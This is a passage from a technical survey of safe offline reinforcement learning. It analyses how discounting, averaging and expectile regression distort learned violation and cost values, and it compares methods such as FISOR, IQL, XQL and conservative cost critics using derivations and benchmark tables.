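Suppose that a violation is unavoidable and $k$ steps away, and let $x_k$ be the discounted violation value at that distance. At the violation itself $x_0=M$, because no value can exceed $M$. One step earlier $h=-1$, and in general

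$$x_k=-(1-\gamma)+\gamma x_{k-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_k+1=\gamma\,(x_{k-1}+1).$$

Applying this $k$ times gives

$$x_k=\gamma^k(M+1)-1.$$

The true violation value is $M$ at every distance, but the discounted value falls with distance and eventually becomes negative. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $M=25$, it becomes negative at $k=325$, so a state counts as safe even when a violation is certain, if that violation is at least 325 steps away. With $M=1$, the value becomes negative at $k=69$.

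This horizon is $\ln(M+1)/(-\ln\gamma)$, so a larger $M$ extends it only slowly. At $\gamma=0.99$, multiplying $M+1$ by ten adds 229 steps. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 has a much larger effect, moving the sign change to 3,257 steps, but the error then takes about 693 rounds to halve.

With exact values, the discount can only cause errors in which unsafe states are classified as safe. Because $\mathcal{B}V(s)$ is a weighted average of $h(s)$ and a maximum that is at least $h(s)$, it never exceeds that maximum. The discounted value therefore never exceeds $V_h^*$, and the set where it is at most zero contains the whole zero-violation set and possibly some unsafe states.

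The horizon also depends on how severe the violation is. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded $h$ that combines the overlap between a car and an obstacle with a measure of how close the car is to losing stability, and estimates a discounted violation value from recordings of extreme driving. With a graded $h$, a slight contact gives only a small positive number. If $h$ stays at −1 until a violation of size 0.1, then at $\gamma=0.99$ the discounted value is negative ten steps before the contact. A large fixed $M$ avoids this because every violation then counts as severe.

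Whether the distortion matters in practice depends on how early violations become unavoidable. The braking car described earlier needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s, or 40 steps if the agent acts ten times per second, which is well within the 325. The risk is greater for systems that respond slowly relative to the time between actions, such as large ships.

### How averaging hides rare violations

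Zheng and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues train a network $Q_h(s,a)$ by minimising the squared difference between its output and the target

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),V_h(s')\}$$

over the recorded transitions. If the same action can lead to several next states, the output with the smallest squared error is the average of the targets. For the cost value this is correct, because its definition is an expectation. For the violation value, averaging replaces the worst outcome with the mean outcome.

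Suppose that an action in a state without a violation leads to a violation with probability $p$, and otherwise to a state that stays safe for ever. The next state's value is $M$ in the first case and −1 in the second, so the fitted value is

$$Q_h=-(1-\gamma)+\gamma\big[pM-(1-p)\big]=\gamma p(M+1)-1.$$

This is positive only if $p>1/(\gamma(M+1))$. With $\gamma$ close to 1 and $M=25$, the action counts as safe whenever its chance of an immediate violation is below about $1/26$, or 3.8%. With $M=1$, the threshold is about 50%, so an action with a 40% chance of a crash would count as safe, whereas the zero-violation set allows no risk.

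Risks that recur at every step add up. If the agent stays in a state where each step has a probability $p$ of violation, the fitted value is positive when $p>(1-\gamma)/(\gamma M)$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $M=25$, this threshold is only 0.04% per step.

A single formula covers both the distant violations and the rare ones. Let $U(s)$ be the lowest expected discounted cost from $s$ when the first violation costs 1 and ends the run. At a violation $U=1$, and elsewhere $U$ is $\gamma$ times the lowest expected value of $U$ at the next state. With this two-valued $h$, the quantity $(V_h+1)/(M+1)$ satisfies the same equations, so

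$$V_h(s)=(M+1)\,U(s)-1,\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_h(s)\le0\iff U(s)\le\frac{1}{M+1}.$$

With these settings, the zero threshold that Zheng and colleagues describe as a hard constraint is equivalent to a cost budget of $1/26\approx0.038$ on the first violation. A violation that is certain to occur 325 steps from now would use up about the whole budget, and so would a 3.8% chance of an immediate one.

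### Why FISOR uses the violation value

In FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline reinforcement learning), Zheng and colleagues avoid the cost value because it is sensitive to fitting errors near zero.

Suppose each step in violation costs 1, $\gamma=0.99$, and a network's error is 1% of the range of the value it estimates. Cost values range from 0 to 100, so the error is 1, a thousand times the threshold of 0.001 that Zheng and colleagues used in their navigation example. The violation value ranges from −1 to 25, so the error is 0.26. A permanently safe state has a violation value of −1, a full unit below the threshold of 0, so this error is too small to change its sign.

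Zheng and colleagues tested the choice of safety value by replacing the violation value in FISOR with the cost value and training on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. They set the cost limit at 5, stricter than the benchmark's usual limits for these tasks.

| Task | Reward, cost value | Reward, violation value | Normalised cost, cost value | Normalised cost, violation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
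| AntRun | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| BallRun | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| CarRun | −0.33 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| DroneRun | −0.11 | 0.30 | 5.12 | 0.55 |
| AntCircle | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BallCircle | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| CarCircle | 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.16 | 0.11 |
| DroneCircle | −0.21 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

The violation value gave a higher reward than the cost value in every task, averaging 0.39 against −0.03. Zheng and colleagues explain that fitting errors made the estimated unsafe region too large, so the policy became too cautious. This explanation fits the result on CarRun, where the version with the cost value incurred no cost but earned less than the worst recorded episode. It doesn't explain DroneRun, where the same version exceeded the cost limit by a factor of five. One possible reason is that the agent ignores reward in states it classifies as unsafe and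 chooses actions by their estimated cost alone. That choice is close to arbitrary if the estimates for different actions differ mainly because of fitting error.

The experiment also changes two things at once, since the violation value takes a maximum instead of a sum and its threshold is a much larger fraction of its range. The relation between $V_h$ and $U$ suggests that much of the benefit could come from the threshold, because the violation value is a rescaled cost value when $h$ takes only two values.

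The objection to the cost value also applies only when the budget is close to zero. Under a positive budget, like the one Brahmanage and Kumar use, permanently safe states are no longer at the threshold. With a budget of 10 and a fitting error of at most 1, a state with a true cost value of 0 is safely inside the set, and only states with true cost values between 9 and 11 can be misclassified. However, a positive budget is a soft limit, which gives a weaker guarantee.

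### Operators that keep the exact sign

Several authors have looked for a contraction whose solution has exactly the right sign. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh et al.) obtained a contraction whose solution only approximates the true set. Control theorists had a different discounted value with the right sign, but no matching Bellman equation with a proof of contraction until *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki et al., 2026) supplied one.

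They discount each violation by the time until it occurs, and then take the worst. In discrete time, with positive $h$ meaning a violation, the value and its Bellman equation are

$$V(s)=\min_\pi\,\sup_{t\ge0}\,\gamma^t h(s_t),\qquad V(s)=\max\Big\{h(s),\;\gamma\min_a V(s'_a)\Big\}.$$

The supremum, the smallest number that no term exceeds, replaces the maximum because the terms may approach a limit without reaching it. The earlier contraction proof still applies because taking minima and maxima does not widen the gap between two guesses, and multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks it.

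The sign is exact because multiplying $h(s_t)$ by the positive factor $\gamma^t$ can move it towards zero but cannot change its sign. The operator of Fisac and colleagues instead averages the future value with the present $h(s)$. In a state without a violation, $h(s)$ is negative, so repeated averaging can pull a positive value below zero.

But this also removes the margin on the safe side. If a state stays safe forever with $h=-1$, the discounted terms are $-1, -\gamma, -\gamma^2, \ldots$, and their supremum is 0. The table compares the two operators for $\gamma=0.99$ and $M=25$.

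| Steps until an unavoidable violation | Averaging with $h(s)$ | Multiplying by $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 22.6 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| 325 | −0.01 | 0.95 |
| 500 | −0.83 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | −1.00 | 0.001 |
| Never | −1 | 0 |

With exact arithmetic, the right-hand column classifies every state correctly, but a network would have to distinguish 0.001 from 0 on a scale that extends to 25. With the two-valued $h$, the value in this column is $M\,U(s)$, so the zero threshold is again a cost budget of exactly zero, and Zheng and colleagues' objection to the cost value also applies here. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a related approach that sums a running cost along the trajectory. Its update is also a contraction, and the sign of its value gives the exact set of states from which a target can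 be reached.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that because the margins shrink, decisions based on the value's sign become more sensitive to fitting errors as the horizon grows. They avoid this by learning set membership directly instead of a value. They also compare the operator of El-Hajj and colleagues with FISOR on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. They take the correct answers from a separate numerical solution on a grid.

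| Method | Unsafe states counted as safe | Safe states counted as unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Hajj and colleagues | 0.21% | 0.91% | 50 minutes |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 1.4 minutes |

El-Hajj and colleagues' operator was accurate even without a margin, but it had the car's equations of motion, whereas FISOR had only 200,000 recorded transitions. The test's horizons are also short. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 1 and the obstacle a radius of 0.8, so a car heading straight for the obstacle's centre can no longer avoid a collision once it is about 1.5 from that centre, which is only about ten steps before impact.

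Discounting is unlikely to explain FISOR's errors, because it causes errors in the opposite direction and has almost no effect on the sign at ten steps. The jump in $h$ from −1 to 25 is a more likely cause. A network tends to smooth such a jump, and a straight line from −1 to 25 crosses zero 1/26 of the way along, so most of the smoothed zone counts as unsafe. FISOR's estimate of the minimum over recorded actions may also be too high. A large $M$ reduces the errors from discounting and averaging, but it can make a network exclude more safe states near the boundary.

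Lee and colleagues obtain a contraction without any discount. They consider a finite horizon, divide it into time slices, and work backwards from the last slice, where the value is simply $h$. In the notation used here, the value in slice $i$ satisfies

$$V_i(s)=\max\Big\{h(s),\;(1-\beta)\,V_{i+1}(s)+\beta\min_a V_i(s'_a)\Big\},\qquad \beta=\frac{\Delta_{\text{time}}}{\Delta_{\text{time}}+\Delta_{\text{space}}}.$$

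$\Delta_{\text{time}}$ is the interval between slices, and $\Delta_{\text{space}}$ is how long the system moves under action $a$ to reach $s'_a$. The later slice $V_{i+1}$ is already known, so only the second term depends on the current guess, and its weight $\beta$ is below 1. If the two intervals are equal, every round at least halves the error. Lee and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the undiscounted value as both intervals shrink to zero, so the margins do not decay with the horizon. However, an error in one slice can carry over in full to the slice before it, and errors from many slices can add up.

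The methods of El-Hajj et al. and Lee et al. are not ready for offline use because both calculate training targets by simulating the system with known equations of motion, which an offline dataset does not provide. El-Hajj et al. also leave open whether their method converges when a network represents the value, because fitting the network after each round can break the contraction property.

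## Expectile regression in place of the best action

Both safety Bellman equations contain a minimum over actions. Expectile regression replaces this minimum with a value between the average and the minimum over the recorded actions, so it never requires an estimate for an unrecorded action.

### What an expectile is

Newey and Powell introduced expectiles in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing* (1987). The mean of a random quantity $X$ is the number $m$ that minimises the expected squared difference $(X-m)^2$. The $\tau$-expectile, for $\tau$ between 0 and 1, minimises the expected value of a lopsided version of the same loss:

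$$L^\tau(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}_{u<0}\big|\,u^2,\qquad u=X-m.$$

Values of $X$ above $m$ have weight $\tau$ and values below it have weight $1-\tau$. Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives the first-order condition

$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-m,0)\big]=(1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(m-X,0)\big].$$

At $\tau=0.5$, $m$ is the mean of $X$. As $\tau$ falls towards 0, values of $X$ below $m$ dominate the loss, so $m$ moves down towards the smallest possible value of $X$, and as $\tau$ rises towards 1, $m$ moves up towards the largest.

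In the strait example, 90% of the recorded crews crossed at a cost of 3 and the others at a cost of 0, so the average of 2.7 wrongly excluded the entrance at a budget of 2. For $\tau=0.1$ the condition is $0.1\times0.9\times(3-m)=0.9\times0.1\times m$, which gives $m=1.5$, and the entrance correctly counts as safe. For $\tau=0.2$ the expectile is 2.08, which exceeds the budget, so the entrance is wrongly excluded again.

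### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2022) used expectiles for ordinary offline learning in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. Their method, known as IQL, trains two networks by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[L^\tau\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)\big],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\big],$$

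where $D$ is the dataset. For rewards $\tau$ is above 0.5, so $V(s)$ approaches the highest $Q$ among the actions recorded in $s$. The second loss then uses $V(s')$ where the Bellman equation has $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. Neither loss needs the value of an unrecorded action, and neither needs a policy. In practice, $\mathcal{L}_V$ uses a slowly updated copy of the $Q$ network to keep training steady. Brahmanage and Kumar move this copy 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each step.

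Keswani and colleagues restate the result that, as $\tau$ approaches 1, the $V(s)$ learned by expectile regression approaches the maximum of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions that the behaviour policy takes with positive probability.

IQL needs two networks because chance and the choice of action both cause variation in the data. Suppose that a state has only one action, which leads to a cost of 0 with probability 0.2 and a cost of 10 with probability 0.8. Its expected cost is 8. An expectile fitted directly to the outcomes with $\tau=0.1$ would be 3.08, which is too low because the agent cannot choose the outcome. IQL avoids this error by fitting $Q$ with the ordinary squared loss, which averages over next states, and applying the expectile only to differences between actions.

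### Reversing the direction for safety values

Safety values need a minimum, so the expectile has to be a low one. Brahmanage and Kumar keep the ordinary loss and choose $\tau_C\le0.5$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{V_C}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[L^{\tau_C}\big(Q_C(s,a)-V_C(s)\big)\big],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{Q_C}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\big[\big(c(s,a)+\gamma V_C(s')-Q_C(s,a)\big)^2\big].$$

Zheng and colleagues reverse the loss instead and keep $\tau$ above 0.5. For the violation value, FISOR minimises

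$$\mathcal{L}_{V_h}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[L^{\tau}_{\text{rev}}\big(Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s)\big)\big],\qquad L^{\tau}_{\text{rev}}(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}_{u>0}\big|\,u^2,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{Q_h}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\big[\big(Q_h(s,a)-y_h\big)^2\big],\qquad y_h=\gamma\max\{V_h(s'),\,h(s)\}+(1-\gamma)\,h(s).$$

The two conventions describe the same family of losses. The reversed loss gives positive differences the weight $1-\tau$ and negative differences the weight $\tau$. The ordinary loss gives exactly these weights when its parameter is $1-\tau$, so

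$$L^{\tau}_{\text{rev}}(u)=L^{1-\tau}(u).$$

FISOR's setting of 0.9 is therefore equivalent to a $\tau$ of 0.1 in the usual convention. Brahmanage and Kumar use less extreme values of 0.2 for Bullet-Safety-Gym, 0.3 for Safety-Gymnasium and 0.4 for MetaDrive. Keswani and colleagues also use the reversed loss and call the result a lower expectile.

A cost value learned alongside IQL can estimate a particular policy's cost instead of the minimum. *C2IQL*, by Liu, Li and Zhang, does this for the policy that the reward expectile implies. This estimate is a more direct way to check whether that reward-seeking policy meets its limit, but it gives only that policy's own safe set.

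### The estimate depends on how often the safe action was recorded

Suppose that a state has two recorded actions. The safe one has a future cost of 0 and makes up a share $p$ of the records. The unsafe one has a future cost of 10 and makes up the rest. The first-order condition is $\tau(1-p)(10-V)=(1-\tau)\,p\,V$, and its solution is

$$V=\frac{10\,\tau(1-p)}{\tau(1-p)+(1-\tau)p}.$$

The true minimum is 0 whatever the value of $p$, but the expectile varies widely.

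| Share of safe action | $\tau=0.5$ | $\tau=0.3$ | $\tau=0.2$ | $\tau=0.1$ | $\tau=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 8.00 | 6.32 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 9.00 | 7.94 | 6.92 | 5.00 | 0.83 |
| 2% | 9.80 | 9.55 | 9.25 | 8.45 | 3.31 |

With a budget of 5, the condition $V\le5$ simplifies to $p\ge\tau$. At $\tau=0.1$, the state counts as safe if and only if at least a tenth of the recorded actions were safe. The test therefore depends on how often the people or programs that produced the data chose safe actions, whereas the existence of a safe action depends only on the environment.

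More data in the same proportions would not help, because the expectile would stay the same. But changing the proportions can move the boundary of the learned set. Removing near-duplicate episodes, as Liu and colleagues did for DSRL, may therefore change which states count as safe, even though the environment stays the same.

With exact fitting, the error is always in the direction of too much cost. The first-order condition makes $V$ a weighted average of the recorded actions' values, so $V$ is the cost value of a real policy. This policy takes each action with its recorded frequency multiplied by $\tau$ if the action is worse than $V$ and by $1-\tau$ if it is better, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with $p=0.2$ and $\tau=0.1$, it takes the unsafe action 31% of the time, compared with 80% in the data. No policy can cost less than $V_C^*$, so for $\tau$ below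 0.5,

$$V_C^*\;\le\;\text{minimum over recorded actions}\;\le\;\text{expectile}\;\le\;V_C^{\pi_\beta}.$$

The corresponding safe sets are nested in the opposite order. The behaviour policy's set is the smallest, and lowering $\tau$ enlarges the learned set towards the largest set that the recorded actions can support.

The violation value is more sensitive to how often each action appears in the data when $M$, the value of $h$ at a violation, is large. Suppose a state without a violation has two recorded actions, one that leads to permanent safety and one that causes a violation at the next step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $M=25$, their $Q_h$ values are −1 and 24.74. Their weighted average is at most zero only if the unsafe action's weight is at most $1/25.74$, or 3.9%. By the first-order condition at FISOR's setting, this requires the safe action to make up at least 73% of the records. With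 $M=1$, the required share would be 10%.

As shown earlier, a large $M$ protects against overlooking distant or improbable violations. But it also makes FISOR exclude states where most of the recorded behaviour was dangerous, even if the data include a safe action. This probably contributed to FISOR's errors in Wang and Zhang's test with the simulated car.

Expectile regression can also produce contradictory estimates. When the safe action is rare, the $Q_h$ network may correctly give that action a negative value while $V_h$ is positive at the same state. Keswani and colleagues leave such transitions out of policy training because they contradict the identity $V_h^*(s)=\min_aQ_h^*(s,a)$. But an expectile can cause this contradiction even when both networks fit their targets perfectly, so the rule may discard rare examples of escaping danger.

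### How the bias grows over successive decisions

Bootstrapping carries an overestimate at one decision back to all the decisions before it. Suppose that the agent faces $k$ decisions in a row. At each one, the safe action costs nothing and leads to the next decision, while the unsafe action costs 10 and ends the run. Let $V_k$ be the learned value with $k$ decisions left, with $V_0=0$. Ignoring the discount, the first-order condition at each decision gives

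$$V_k=10\,w+(1-w)\,V_{k-1},\qquad w=\frac{\tau(1-p)}{\tau(1-p)+(1-\tau)p},$$

and therefore

$$V_k=10\,\big[1-(1-w)^k\big].$$

The lowest achievable cost is still 0, because the agent can take the safe action every time. With $\tau=0.1$, the learned values are:

| Decisions left | $p=0.2$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.08 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 5.21 | 1.90 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 6.68 | 2.71 | 0.36 |
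| 5 | 8.41 | 4.10 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 9.75 | 6.51 | 1.15 |

If the safe action makes up a fifth of the records, the state's value is within a budget of 5 with one decision left but exceeds it with two. If the safe action makes up half, the value exceeds the budget with seven decisions left. Even at 90%, it does so with 57 left. Discounting slows this growth but does not always keep the value within the budget. At $\gamma=0.99$, an endless series of such decisions still has a value of about 5.5 when $p=0.9$.

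Episodes in the benchmark tasks can last hundreds of steps, but the choice of action at a single step rarely makes the difference between no cost and a very high cost. Where the recorded actions all lead to similar costs, the expectile is close to the minimum and adds little error. The bias should therefore be worst in situations that require a long sequence of correct actions, such as steering a ship through dense traffic, when the recorded crews rarely completed it.

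### Fitting errors push the other way

The expectile is guaranteed not to fall below the true minimum only if the $Q$ values are accurate. Suppose that every recorded action in a state has a true cost of 5, but the network estimates 4 for half of them and 6 for the other half. The average is still 5, but the expectile at $\tau=0.1$ is 4.2. Restricting the estimate to recorded actions makes such errors smaller, but a low expectile still gives more weight to the underestimates that remain.

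Continuous states also cause underestimates. A dataset rarely contains two different actions from exactly the same state, so the $V$ network in effect compares actions from similar states. The braking car needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If the network cannot tell apart cars 11 metres and 9 metres from the wall, a low expectile gives both a value close to that of the car at 11 metres, which can stop.

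The same problem affects random environments. If each pair of state and action appears only once, a flexible $Q$ network may memorise the outcome that followed, and the expectile then again attributes a lucky outcome to a better action. Zheng et al. and Keswani et al. train two $Q_h$ networks and use the higher value to counter underestimates, which is a small version of the ensembles and penalties that other methods use.

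Choosing $\tau$ is therefore a compromise. A high value excludes states whose safe actions are rare in the data, and a low value admits states whose costs the network underestimates. The best setting depends on how often each action appears in the dataset and how accurate the network is, neither of which the user knows exactly.

### What changing the expectile did in experiments

Zheng and colleagues varied $\tau$ in their small navigation task among hazards, where they could check the learned region against the true one. They computed the true region by braking and turning away from the hazards as hard as possible from each state. Half of the 100,000 recorded steps came from a fully trained agent and half from a randomly initialised one. Smaller values of their reversed $\tau$, which correspond to higher ordinary expectiles, produced a smaller learned region, as the theory predicts. They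 consider this acceptable because a region that is too small still leads to a safe policy.

Zheng and colleagues also varied $\tau$ in CarPush1, a benchmark task in which a car pushes a box to a goal. A larger reversed $\tau$ made the policy more aggressive and a smaller one made it more conservative, but neither change had much effect on whether the policy met the cost limit. The policy may have hidden part of the effect of $\tau$, because it generates several candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest $Q_h$. They used 0.9 for all 26 tasks in their main comparison.

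Brahmanage and Kumar tried three values of the ordinary $\tau_C$ in eight tasks, with larger effects:

| Task | Cost, 0.2 | Cost, 0.3 | Cost, 0.4 | Reward, 0.2 | Reward, 0.3 | Reward, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopperVelocity | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 2.19 | 0.98 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| PointPush1 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
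| PointPush2 | 1.07 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| AntRun | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| BallRun | 0.07 | 3.09 | 3.79 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| CarRun | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| DroneRun | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

The table contradicts the paper's statement that a lower expectile encourages "a more conservative cost estimate". In six of the eight tasks, the normalised cost fell as $\tau_C$ rose from 0.2 to 0.3 and again from 0.3 to 0.4. In SwimmerVelocity, it was lower at 0.4 than at 0.2. Excluding BallRun, the average cost was 1.09 at 0.2, 0.59 at 0.3 and 0.40 at 0.4. A lower expectile gives lower cost estimates, which admit more states and actions, so the policy incurs higher costs.

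The disagreement may be partly about words. A low expectile estimates the cost of behaving very cautiously. The assumed policy is therefore conservative, but assuming future caution makes the estimate a permissive test of whether the present state is safe. A strict test can sharply reduce reward. In DroneRun with $\tau_C=0.4$, the drone incurred no cost but earned slightly less reward than the worst recorded episode.

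The table has no error bars, and results on these tasks vary a lot. In the main results, for example, DroneRun's cost of 0.54 has a reported spread of 0.91. Any single difference is therefore weak evidence, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be chance. If $\tau_C$ had no effect and the tasks were independent, each task would have a one-in-six chance of showing a fall at both steps, and the chance of at least six of the eight tasks doing so would be below one in 2,000.

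BallRun is the clear exception, with a cost that rose from 0.07 to 3.79. The cost expectile may not be the main cause, because BallRun's cost is also unstable when Brahmanage and Kumar change the separate expectile for reward, going from 0.07 at 0.5 to 3.30 at 0.6 and 2.43 at 0.7. Another possible explanation is how they train the policy. They pair each recorded action with budgets at least as large as its estimated cost. If the estimates are too high, the training data contains few examples with small budgets, and the policy has to extrapolate when it is tested with one.

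Brahmanage and Kumar also report better results with smaller $\tau_C$, but this holds for only some of the tasks. The only setting at which all four Safety-Gymnasium tasks (top half of the table) stay within the limit is 0.3. For the four Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks it is 0.2, and Brahmanage and Kumar chose these settings for the two families. A user with only a dataset could not make this comparison, because measuring a policy's cost requires running it.

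To check the size of the learned set, Brahmanage and Kumar measured the share of recorded state-action pairs whose estimated cost was within the budget. At a budget of 5, the share was 99% in CarPush1 and 65% in AntCircle, and at 15 it was nearly 100% in most tasks. They conclude that the set is not too restrictive. But underestimated costs would also produce high percentages, so this result does not show that the admitted actions are safe.

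In the other check, the cost networks received only 20% of their full training, and the final policy had a higher cost in all six tasks tested. The cost rose from 0.39 to 0.60 in CarGoal1, from 0.50 to 2.79 in CarCircle1, and from 0.53 to 2.49 in CarCircle2. Brahmanage and Kumar call the effect minor, which fits CarGoal1 but not the two CarCircle tasks. A likely reason for the higher costs is that bootstrapping passes costs backwards gradually, so partly trained networks underestimate costs far ahead.

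### Other asymmetric losses

Expectiles are one of several ways to approach a minimum without evaluating unrecorded actions, and some classifiers of safe states apply the same lopsided weights to yes-or-no labels. Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023) use an exponential loss in *Extreme Q-Learning*, or XQL. Turned round for costs, it has the solution

$$V(s)=-\beta\,\ln\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\big[e^{-Q(s,a)/\beta}\big],$$

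where the number $\beta>0$ has the role of $\tau$. As $\beta$ falls to 0, $V$ approaches the minimum over recorded actions.

In the example with costs of 0 and 10, XQL with $\beta=1$ gives a value of 1.61 when the safe action makes up 20% of the records and 3.91 when it makes up 2%. Both values are within a budget of 5, whereas the expectile at $\tau=0.1$ rejected the second state. At 0.2% the XQL value is 6.19, which exceeds the budget, so the result still depends on how often the safe action appears in the records. The exponential loss is also more vulnerable to fitting errors. If every action truly costs 10 but the network estimates 0 for 2% of them, XQL again gives 3.91 and admits an unsafe state, while the expectile gives 8.45 and rejects it.

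*Offline RL with No OOD Actions* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a third loss. The method, which Brahmanage and Kumar call SparseQL, ignores actions much worse than the current value and weights the others by how good they are. Brahmanage and Kumar say their framework works with all three losses, but they chose IQL for convenience and stability. Their benchmark results use only expectiles.

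## Conservative cost estimates and missing actions

Expectile regression compares only recorded actions, but the largest safe set depends on the lowest cost that any action can achieve. A method that searches for low costs also picks out estimates that are low by mistake. It then includes false safe states, from which every action exceeds the budget. Most remedies raise the cost estimates of actions that the data do not support, but raising them too far excludes states that are safe.

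### How a minimum turns errors into false safe states

Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true cost of 5, and the cost estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the smallest of ten such errors averages −1.54, so the expected minimum estimate is about 3.46. With a budget of 4, the state should be outside the safe set, but in 82% of cases at least one estimate is below 4 and the state is wrongly included.

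With 100 actions, the expected minimum falls to 2.49. Smaller errors raise it. With ten actions and an error standard deviation of 0.5, the expected minimum is 4.23, though the state is still included in the safe set 21% of the time.

Averaging over actions would remove this bias, but it would also exclude safe states, as it did at the entrance to the strait. The estimates alone cannot distinguish an action that has a low cost from one that only appears to. The remedies therefore need other information, such as how often the dataset contains the action or how much several estimates disagree.

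### Raising the cost of unfamiliar actions

Kumar and colleagues introduced conservative Q-learning in 2020 for rewards. It lowers the estimated value of actions that a policy might choose but the data rarely contain. In *VOCE* (2023), Guan, Chen and colleagues reverse the sign of the penalty for costs. Their cost network minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y)^2\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big].$$

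Here $y$ is the usual Bellman target, $\mu$ is a distribution that proposes unfamiliar actions, and $\alpha>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term fits the data, and the second pushes up the estimates for the proposed actions. If $Q_C$ could take any value at each pair of state and action, setting the derivative to zero would give

$$Q_C(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[y]+\alpha\,\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

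The increase is largest for actions that are likely under $\mu$ but rare under the behaviour policy. With $\alpha=0.2$, the cost estimate for an action with probability 0.5 under $\mu$ rises by 0.2 if the action makes up half of the records, and by 2 if it makes up 5% of them.

Guan and colleagues prove that a large enough $\alpha$ makes the estimate an upper bound on the true cost, with high probability. For a pair that occurs $n$ times in the data, their condition is

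$$\alpha\ge\frac{K\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)},$$

where $K$ depends on the environment and the desired confidence. Four times as many records halve the required penalty. But the proof assumes that $\mu$ proposes only actions that the behaviour policy takes. For an action that never occurs in the data, $\pi_\beta$ is zero and the loss has no minimum, because no squared error holds the estimate down. In a neural network, the weights that it shares between actions limit the rise. The size of the penalty for truly missing actions therefore depends on the network and its training, and the theorem does not cover it.

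In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train an agent online using a critic (a network that estimates values) that deliberately overestimates danger. They prove an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. Online learning limits the damage from excessive caution because the agent keeps collecting data about the actions it is still allowed to take. An offline agent collects no new data, so it cannot correct overestimates this way.

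Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that simple combinations of safe and offline methods learn only suboptimal policies. Their own method, CPQ, also raises the costs of out-of-distribution actions, and it changes the reward update as well:

$$Q_R(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}_{Q_C(s',a')\le\delta}\;Q_R(s',a')\big].$$

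A next action whose estimated cost exceeds the budget contributes no reward. In the strait example, with a budget of 2 and a policy that crosses the lane 90% of the time, the state one step before the entrance has a reward value of $0.9\times(0.9\times9+0.1\times8.1)\approx8.02$ without the indicator. With the indicator, only the detour counts and the value is 0.73, so the agent gains little by heading for the entrance unless it will take the detour there.

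The blocked update works as a penalty only if rewards are positive. If every step of an endless task has a reward of −1, a safe policy is worth −100 at $\gamma=0.99$, so a blocked action looks better because it contributes zero. Errors in the cost estimate can also cause the update to overwrite correct reward estimates. Guan and colleagues object that cutting off trajectories that exceed the limit makes it hard to find the policy with the highest reward.

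### The larger of two cost critics

A less demanding precaution is to train two safety networks and use the higher estimate. For reward, Keswani and colleagues use the lower of two estimates.

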